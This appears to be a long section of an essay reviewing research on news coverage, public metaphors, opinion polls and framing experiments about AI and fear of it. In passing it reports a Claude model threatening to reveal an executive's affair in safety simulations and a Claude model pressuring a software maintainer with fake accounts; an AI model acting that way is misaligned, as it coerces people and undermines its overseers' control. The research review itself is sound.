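Of these studies, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers the longest period. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and kept about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed.

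Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI, which Fast and Horvitz illustrate with Skynet, more than tripled after the 1980s. The association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, so journalists began to write more about losing control after that link had weakened.

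The evidence for the rise in that fear is only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers saw it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. Newspaper articles also can't fully support the claim in the paper's title, since the people who write for the *New York Times* are hardly typical of the public.

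Business set the agenda for news coverage of AI in Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of articles, though these did not necessarily all repeat his line about the demon.

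The British study's other well-known figure, a third, has been reported in two ways. The press release says that a third of articles relied on industry sources. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says that industry supplied a third of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities did. The second version fits Brennen and Nielsen's own summary better. Either way, people with a commercial interest in AI had a large part in explaining it to British readers.

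Chuan and colleagues found much the same in America. Business was the main topic of 35 per cent of the 399 articles, and science and technology of 24 per cent. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53 per cent) than a risk (48 per cent). Only 34 articles were mainly about threats, and 15 were mainly about science fiction. When journalists raised a threat to human existence, they tended to be vague about it, but they described lost jobs and invasions of privacy in some detail.

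*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small thesis study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science" was one of the two most common frames, but that most stories were positive. The frame can be common even in positive coverage because a journalist can mention the possibility of a runaway machine in an article that is mainly about a useful product.

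### The chatbots that "invented a language"

An experiment from 2017 shows how ordinary research can be turned into a frightening story. In June, researchers at Facebook described two programs that bargained over books, hats and balls, which each program valued differently. Training rewarded the programs for getting a good deal but not for using correct grammar, so their English became garbled when they practised on each other. One produced the line "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continued in the same way. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the English readable.

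At the end of July, news sites reported that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language. The *Sun* illustrated its version with scary-looking androids. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that researchers constantly change the settings of experiments, and that doing so is not the same as shutting down an AI.

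Most of the story had some basis. The programs had drifted away from English, and the researchers had stopped this. The journalists added the panic and the suggestion that the programs were hiding something, which turned a routine correction into a story about adults getting rid of a bad child. A researcher sorting news coverage by theme would be right to put these articles under loss of control, although nobody had lost control of the programs.

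### Danger, benefit or business

The content analyses published in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe older news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. Benefits were more prominent in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The most common complaint, in 53 per cent, was that AI didn't work very well. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Christine Emba of the *Washington Post*, one of the gloomier writers, used the image of a monstrous birth when she wrote that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

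The balance between benefit and danger depended heavily on the newspaper. Half of the *Washington Post*'s articles stressed dangers, while 58 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s stressed benefits. The balance also varied with the sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent stressed benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the journalists' minds, since a reporter planning a favourable article may see no need to call a critic.

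In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The sample ends on 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most common frame was progress, at about 36 per cent of all the frames coders found, followed by scientific uncertainty at 16 per cent and economic consequences at 13 per cent. Zai and colleagues put AI as humanity's saviour and AI as its downfall into one category, "boon and bane", so the total for that category does not measure fear.

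Zai and colleagues also used software to analyse the same articles. Both the human coders and the software identified progress as the leading frame, but the coders mostly recorded AI as helping people, while the software mostly recorded it as doing damage. They attribute the difference to the software's poor handling of context. This is a reason to be careful with large automated counts of frightening news.

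Research on news coverage since ChatGPT's release is less settled. According to Vicsek and colleagues, there were so many articles that most researchers studied only headlines or parts of the text. Some found more emphasis on risk than before, and one found that coverage was still mainly positive. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, which found them more critical than people had assumed. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that journalists' attention to most kinds of risk varies by country, except for privacy and security.

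Up to 2022, news coverage of AI emphasized benefits somewhat more often than dangers, and business accounted for much of the positive coverage. The emphasis on danger has probably grown since then. In September 2026, CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all carried Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). No published count appears to cover the years since 2022, so there is too little evidence to say that danger now dominates the news as a whole. Most articles about AI may still be about products and share prices.

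### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the public's own images of AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They lost four months to technical problems, which left 12 months of data. The sample matched the American population in gender, ethnicity, education and age.

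Cheng and colleagues asked each person, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" People completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words, and the researchers told them there were no wrong answers. The survey blocked copying and pasting to stop people from asking a chatbot, and the researchers later threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors.

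They sorted the metaphors in three steps:

1. A language model turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar numbers. Software then grouped about 80 per cent of the answers into 50 clusters.
2. The researchers read the clusters and merged those that expressed the same idea, until they agreed on 20. For example, a chef combining ingredients joined a cluster about stringing ideas together.
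3. The software compared each leftover answer with the centre of each cluster and added it to the nearest one if it was close enough. About a tenth of the answers still fitted nowhere.

The table gives the clusters closest to the images of the newborn, the demon and the enemy, with a few ordinary ones for comparison.

| AI is like a ... | Share of answers | Change over the period | What people wrote |
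|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | A very smart calculator |
| Robot | 8% | Rising | A robot that tries to think; the Terminator |
| Computer | 7% | Falling | A computer that is actively thinking |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change | A genie that can create good and bad things |
| Child | 4% | Rising | It learns from those around it |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change | A dog learning tricks; a tame wolf |
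| God | 1% | Rising | It knows everything |
| Figure from folklore | 1% | No clear change | A fairy godmother; a ghost |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change | It uses other people's writing and drawings |

The child is a real but small part of how Americans think about AI, with 419 answers. It was more common among people aged 18 to 37 than among older people. Most of those who chose it were thinking of the kind of child De Kai describes, one that absorbs what the people around it do. One person compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", an image similar to Hinton's tiger cub.

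Devils were rare. They belong to the folklore cluster, which has only 78 answers and also includes angels, Icarus and the fairy godmother. A few more devils may be among the answers that fit no cluster. Images of AI as an enemy are harder to count because the robot cluster mixes the Terminator with harmless machines, but the whole cluster makes up only 8 per cent of answers.

Cheng and colleagues then gave every answer three scores. For anthropomorphism, they asked a language model how likely a human pronoun would be in place of "AI":

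score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

A metaphor counts as human if its score is above zero. A teacher counts, because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher", but a library doesn't. To measure warmth, the researchers took a long list of words that earlier research had tied to warmth or coldness, and averaged the numbers for the warm words and for the cold words. They subtracted the cold average from the warm one to get a direction, then scored each answer from −1 to 1 by how closely it pointed that way. They scored competence in the same way.

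On average, all the common metaphors portrayed AI as competent, and all except the thief portrayed it as warm. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

The warmth scores are a crude measure of what people felt, because they only measure whether an answer resembles a set of words. "It grinds my gears", which means that AI is annoying, scored as warm, and so did "Shoddy thief". Averages over hundreds of answers should be more reliable than single scores, but they would still be wrong if the method tended to mistake complaints for warmth. The examples suggest that the scores weren't very misleading overall, since people who compared AI to a child or a genie mostly wrote about learning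 and helpfulness.

People's metaphors for AI were also somewhat related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell whether the metaphor or the level of trust came first, and only experiments can settle that.

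Very few of these 11,790 people described AI as a monster. Presumably many more would have if the public mainly saw it that way, so this is strong evidence that it didn't, at least up to August 2024. People may still have been afraid of AI. They were asked how it works, which encourages a description of the machinery, and someone who expects AI to take over the world could still answer that it works like a search engine.

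### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters usually describe an idea to people and ask what they think of it. In a British survey published in 2019, Cave, Dihal and their colleague Kate Coughlan presented 1,078 people with eight possible futures, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. When asked to explain AI, a quarter of the sample mentioned robots. The survey shows that the British found the stories worrying when researchers described them, but it didn't measure how often they thought of such stories on their own.

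Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and the share has hardly changed since.

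That steady figure may hide a shift toward more negative views. Pew asked 5,273 adults other questions in October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more of them now worry that AI is moving too fast. More also expect it to harm schools and the environment, and young adults account for much of that increase. These are practical complaints that can be explained without monster imagery. People in other countries have practical complaints too. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries in which people were pessimistic about jobs and inequality.

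Fear of catastrophe is also widespread, but the figures depend on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were about it. A Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults, cited by SmarterArticles, asked how likely they thought it was. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares political groups. The table shows the results of all three.

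| Poll of American adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

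The Quinnipiac figure of 73 per cent is the highest, but the question was also the easiest to say yes to. People can be somewhat concerned about something that could happen without thinking it likely, as most are about a fire at home. The Yahoo question was harder to say yes to, so its 53 per cent is more striking, especially since the poll came almost a year before Coxon resigned.

Headlines can make such results sound even stronger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of people in a September poll saw a "moderate risk". Landymore (2026) titled an article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* because most people in a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity, which is a much milder response than terror.

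In 2023, YouGov found that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Since then, the figure has risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives, so the concern is now more common among liberals.

Few people want to give up AI altogether. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

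### Why warm comparisons and worry go together

About half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI when Cheng and colleagues collected Americans' metaphors for it in 2023 and 2024. In the Pew surveys, the share was 52 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. During the same months, Americans were comparing AI to assistants and teachers, in increasingly warm terms. The dates therefore don't support the idea that Americans were fond of AI at first and became frightened later.

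Part of the explanation is that a metaphor for how AI works describes a product people already use, while a question about human survival is about systems that don't exist yet. In the Yahoo News survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and 63 per cent of all adults surveyed thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Someone can consistently hold both views, finding today's chatbots helpful and fearing what later systems might do.

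A warm image can also contain worry. An office worker might fear an excellent assistant because the employer may decide that the assistant makes the worker unnecessary. Lemoine's child might turn out badly. Cheng and colleagues' method would probably score the child as warm and might miss the worry, since the survey collected one comparison, not a forecast.

The other part of the explanation is that many people are more afraid of other people than of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone with those opinions could reasonably describe AI as a helpful assistant and still worry a great deal about who uses it.

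## Whether the images change what people believe

In one survey, Americans who called AI a thief trusted it less than those who called it a god, but the survey could not show whether the image or the opinion came first. A survey experiment can, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should start with similar opinions, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the texts.

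### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or virus. People who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading.

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested whether the metaphor used for crime changes how people want to deal with it. In one experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Students who read about a beast were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus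 were more likely to propose reforms, such as reducing poverty and improving education. In a second experiment, with 347 people online, the two reports differed by only one word, and the answers still differed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe the differences as larger than those between Democrats and Republicans.

The word had to be part of the report to have this effect. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave similar answers. In the last two experiments, people chose which of four issues to investigate further, such as the schools or the prisons. The metaphor influenced their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in the facts that follow. Readers did not notice the metaphor's influence and,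 when asked what had influenced them most, pointed to the statistics. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the pair found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

If images of AI worked the same way, a journalist who opened an article with the word "demon" could push readers towards banning a model they would otherwise have wanted to retrain, and few of them would know the word had influenced them.

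Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the report on Addison contained several other metaphors that suit a beast or a virus, such as weakened "defense systems". They also noted that nobody had read a version without a metaphor or stated an opinion before reading. So they wrote plainer versions, added a group who read that crime was a "problem", and in two of their four experiments asked for people's preferences before and after they read the report. The first experiment was in Dutch and concerned a real city, Almere. The other three were in the United States and used Addison.

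None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem. The first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, and they made the fourth experiment large enough.

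Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated their tests in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) and again found an effect. They also found that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies. This shift may help explain the conflicting results, because a metaphor can do little to sway people who already agree on a remedy.

*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments on media priming, the influence of media content on people's later judgements and behaviour. The meta-analysis found such influence in many areas of life, but priming includes much besides metaphor, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute over metaphors like these. The most likely reading of the crime experiments, much weaker than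 the 2011 claim, is that a one-word metaphor sometimes has a small effect, which depends on the rest of the text and on what readers already think.

### A travel agent called "toddler"

One experiment tested an image of AI as a child, though only as a label on a product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people plan a holiday, comparing packages and choosing a hotel and flights, by chatting with what they believed was an AI. (Fei-Fei Li, one of the researchers, has since rejected family images of AI.) The "AI" was one of five trained customer-support workers, who did not know what the participant had read about the AI.

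In the first experiment, with 140 people, four groups read beforehand that the bot was "modeled after" a trained professional, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. A fifth group read no description. Other people, who had rated the labels earlier, thought the professional and the executive sounded competent, and the professional and the toddler sounded warm.

People were less willing to keep using the bot if its label suggested competence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness averaged 3.42 if they had read "professional" or "executive" and 4.25 if they had read "toddler" or "teenager", although everyone got much the same service. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast, meaning that people judge an experience by how far it beats or disappoints their expectations. For example, a bot labelled a toddler impresses people if it can compare hotel packages,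 while one labelled a professional disappoints them if it doesn't know the rules on checked luggage. However, people were more willing to cooperate with a bot that had a warm label, and they wrote more to it, 101 words on average against 82.

A second experiment, with 120 people, used five warm labels, from toddler up to trained professional. Only the toddler label made people much more willing to keep using the bot. Their willingness averaged 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional, with the young student and the recent graduate only slightly above the professional.

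Another 80 people, who read a label but didn't chat with the bot, had the opposite preference. Their interest in trying the service scored 3.35 when the label was "trained professional" and 1.63 when it was "toddler". Calling the bot a professional would therefore attract more customers, but they would like it less after using it than if the company had called it a toddler.

These experiments predate ChatGPT by two years, and the gap they relied on has probably shrunk. Someone who has used a current chatbot knows that it can plan a trip, and might think the word "toddler" understates its ability. The experiments also measured customer satisfaction, not fear of AI or support for laws about it. But they lend some support to Bory's suspicion that companies benefit when people see a chatbot as a silly child, because the toddler and teenager labels made people a good deal more patient with the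 bot.

Khadpe and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the different fates of Tay and XiaoIce, Microsoft's two chatbots. Microsoft advertised Tay as an AI with "no chill" and XiaoIce as an "empathetic ear", and people who were shown descriptions of five chatbots rated Tay's as very cold. Perhaps users were crueller to Tay partly because Microsoft's description encouraged it. A look back at five products can't establish this, and they admit that it could not be the whole story.

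How human a system seems in use also affects how people judge it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested versions of a financial-advice chatbot on 1,256 people. In general, people who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, and so saw less risk in following its advice. But people who knew a lot about finance saw more risk when the chatbot seemed human-like. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on robots that also found people trust human-like machines more. This research concerns how designers build a system, though, while critics of the images mostly object to how people describe one.

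### The same articles with and without human words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether the way AI is described changes what people believe about it. The researchers edited three published articles about language models into two versions. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They did the same with three articles about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Each participant read seven or eight pages.

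A fifth group read three alarming texts, which the researchers shortened but did not reword: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

The participants were Americans without a background in computer science, recruited online between January and May 2026. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained, of whom 718 read the edited articles and 97 read the alarming texts. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

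The researchers mainly reported Bayes factors rather than the more familiar p-values. A p-value can count against the idea that a text has no effect, but it can't count in favour of it, so a study that finds nothing may just have been too small. A Bayes factor can count either way. It compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(results, if there is no effect) / P(results, if there is an effect)

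A factor of 8 means the results were eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as they were if it did. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between one third and 3 is inconclusive.

The probability that wording has no effect depends on both the factor and what someone thought beforehand. A reader who started at even odds and then saw a factor of 8 should end up about 89 per cent sure that wording makes no difference. A critic who first thought an effect was four times as likely as no effect should, after seeing the same factor, think no effect is twice as likely as an effect.

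The table shows the Bayes factors for seven of the 13 things Hou and colleagues measured. The middle column compares readers of the human-like and plain versions. The last column compares the answers of people who read the alarming texts with their own earlier answers.

| Subject of the questions | Human-like or plain wording | Alarming texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |
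| How well testing makes AI safe | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| People losing control of AI | 7.1 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing human workers (combined) | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| The user's responsibility for harm | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| The developer's responsibility | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| The AI system's own responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | Inconclusive |

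Human-like wording made little or no difference. Twelve of the 13 results favoured no effect, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The other, about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The results for language models alone were less clear, with seven of 13 favouring no effect.

This is moderate evidence against a noticeable effect and much weaker evidence against a tiny one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must specify how large an effect they would expect if one existed. Hou and colleagues based their figure on an eighth of each scale, which is half a point on a five-point question. When they assumed effects half that size, only two of the 13 results for language models still passed the threshold of 3. A single session also can't show what years of human-like language might do. Almost nine in ten participants had already used chatbots, and they had presumably heard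 people say that AI "thinks" many times.

Hou and colleagues cite two recent studies in which human-like or trust-related wording also did not change people's judgements of AI products overall. Bender, one of the strongest critics of such wording, helped run one of them. Her objection that the wording is inaccurate can still be right, because it doesn't depend on whether the wording changes people's judgements.

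### Whom readers blame

Placani and other critics also worry that talking about AI as if it were a person shifts blame away from companies. Hou and colleagues tested this with short stories about harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. In a more serious one, the chatbot gives wrong information about allergies and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

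The articles that portrayed the AI system as human-like did not shift blame towards it. In every group, people on average held the user most responsible and the system least. The alarming texts also barely changed the rankings of users and developers.

This result counts against a general claim that human-like language protects companies, but it doesn't cover the case critics describe most often. The edited articles explained how AI works and did not report an accident. Ball and others were complaining about news reports of the Hugging Face break-in that left out OpenAI's part in it. Readers can't blame a company for something they haven't been told, so the missing fact may matter more than the human-like verb. Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving it out. Rankings also can't show whether people blame everyone less, since the order would stay the same.

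### What the alarming texts changed

The people who read the alarming texts did change their minds about some things. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32, on scales that run four points from end to end. Both ratings rose slightly on average among readers of the other articles, so the gap between them and the alarmed readers was about half a point on each question, somewhat larger than the drops alone.

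A similar comparison casts doubt on one of the inconclusive results. People agreed slightly less that humans might lose control of AI after reading the alarming texts than before. But the researchers used different statements the second time, and the new ones were harder to accept. One was that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among readers of the alarming texts and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The alarming texts may well have increased this fear, with the harder statements hiding the increase. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

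The alarming texts contained both frightening facts and frightening language, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Since human-like wording made so little difference when the facts stayed the same, the facts probably account for most of the effect. People who learn that a model threatened to expose an affair have a reason to trust safety testing less, however the writer describes the model.

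The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading, and used a language model to count the phrases that described the chatbot as human-like. Readers of the alarming texts used more of these phrases after reading. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below their own threshold for even moderate evidence. If the effect is real, fear may lead people to talk about AI as a person, which is the reverse of what critics mostly worry about. The readers may also have just picked up the language of the texts.

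### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics also argue that stories about extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

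Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening paragraphs, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about catastrophe, one about present harms such as bias and false information, and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

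The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the numbers would be negative.

| Judgement about present harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
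|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers are positive. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted their p-values. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The one negative number, −0.42, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05.

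The −0.42 deserves attention despite the paper's confident title, because it is the largest effect in the table and is what critics would predict. But the third experiment, which was larger and used the same question, showed a slight increase. On balance, reading about catastrophe doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, at least immediately afterwards. People in the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

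Much of the complaint about distraction, however, concerns money and politicians' time, which the experiments did not measure. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't also spend it on discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the argument about distraction, accept that some distraction could occur if people talk very abstractly, discuss only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms. To find out whether it has occurred, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and laws from before and after talk of extinction increased, rather than survey readers.

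### Robots, victims and campaigns

Even contradictory news stories may shift general opinion only a little. In the study of factory robots by Brauner and colleagues, 1,151 people in Germany each read one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. The articles covered safety, jobs or workers' autonomy, with a positive and a negative version for each subject. In one pair, serious injuries would fall by 30 per cent in the positive version and rise by 30 per cent in the negative one.

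Readers noticed the difference and rated the negative articles as much more frightening. Their views of such robots in general moved far less. On scales from 0 to 100, readers of positive articles put the robots' benefits at 64.8 and their overall value at 60.0, while readers of negative articles gave 62.8 and 56.8. Ratings of risk differed by 5.6 points. (Brauner and colleagues conclude that negative articles raised perceived risk, but they appear to have printed the two averages the wrong way round.)

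The two versions of each article made opposite claims, which gave readers good reason to answer differently. If contradictory news moves opinion by two to six points out of 100, changing only the metaphor in an article would probably move it less. The negative articles also led readers who saw high risks to give less weight to the benefits when judging the robots' overall value. The positive articles had no such effect.

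*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which every story about AI risk raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. Readers also found those stories more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. This fits Yglesias's case for vivid warnings, but the experiment tested vivid victims rather than vivid culprits such as the monster and the demon. Someone applying the result would write about the software maintainer whom a Claude model pressured with fake accounts, rather than about the shoggoth.

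People can also be concerned about AI without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. In their account, concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Because they choose messages for a living, they are well placed to see what works, but they also have a professional interest in the answer. They wrote before the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's posts reached a huge audience.

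### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested the images people argue about most. No participant read that AI was a newborn, a demon or a possessed child, and none watched *The Matrix* or *M3GAN* before answering. The bot called "toddler" comes closest, but it was presented as an ordinary toddler and had a database of hotels. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the image of a possessed newborn changes minds or just appeals to people who were already frightened.

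A researcher could test whether the images change what people believe by writing five versions of one news article. All five would report the same incident, such as the attack on a software project in July 2026, with the same facts about the model, the testers and the company, and would differ only in how they describe the model. The description should come in the first sentence, where the metaphor had an effect in the crime experiments, and a few later phrases should support it. The table shows the effect each image should have if readers apply its implications to AI.

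| The model is described as | Remedy readers should prefer | If a later version behaves well, readers should feel |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program | None in particular | Somewhat reassured |
| A faulty product | Repair or recall | Reassured, if someone found the fault |
| A badly raised child | More and better training | Reassured |
| A possessed child | Withdrawal | Suspicious |
| An enemy | Containment or a ban | Suspicious |

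The experiment would have five steps:

1. A week beforehand, participants give their opinions about AI and their own metaphor for it. The delay makes it less likely that these questions affect how they read the article.
2. Each participant reads one version, which the researcher picks at random.
3. Participants divide 100 points of blame among the company, the testers, the users and the AI system, and divide a budget among the possible remedies. Points can show small shifts that a ranking would miss. They also rate their worry about a takeover and about present harms.
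4. Everyone reads the same short report that a newer version of the model passed all its safety tests, and says whether this makes the model seem safer.
5. A month later, they answer the questions from the third step again.

The fourth step matters most. If the image of possession makes good behaviour look like a disguise, the same good news should reassure the "child" group and worry the "possessed" group. Those opposite reactions would be hard to explain by anything other than the image, whereas opinions about remedies could differ for many reasons.

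Many people would have to take part, because the effects are probably small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs about

n = 16 / d²

people in each, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small, each group needs 400 people. If d is 0.1, each needs 1,600, or 8,000 for five groups. This is expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more. Asking for opinions beforehand would reduce the number somewhat.

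Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave 111 AI experts one of four texts. That left about 28 people per text, far too few to detect a small effect. One of the texts was an ordinary news story about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. This is a better comparison than no text, because reading anything about AI may affect people's answers.

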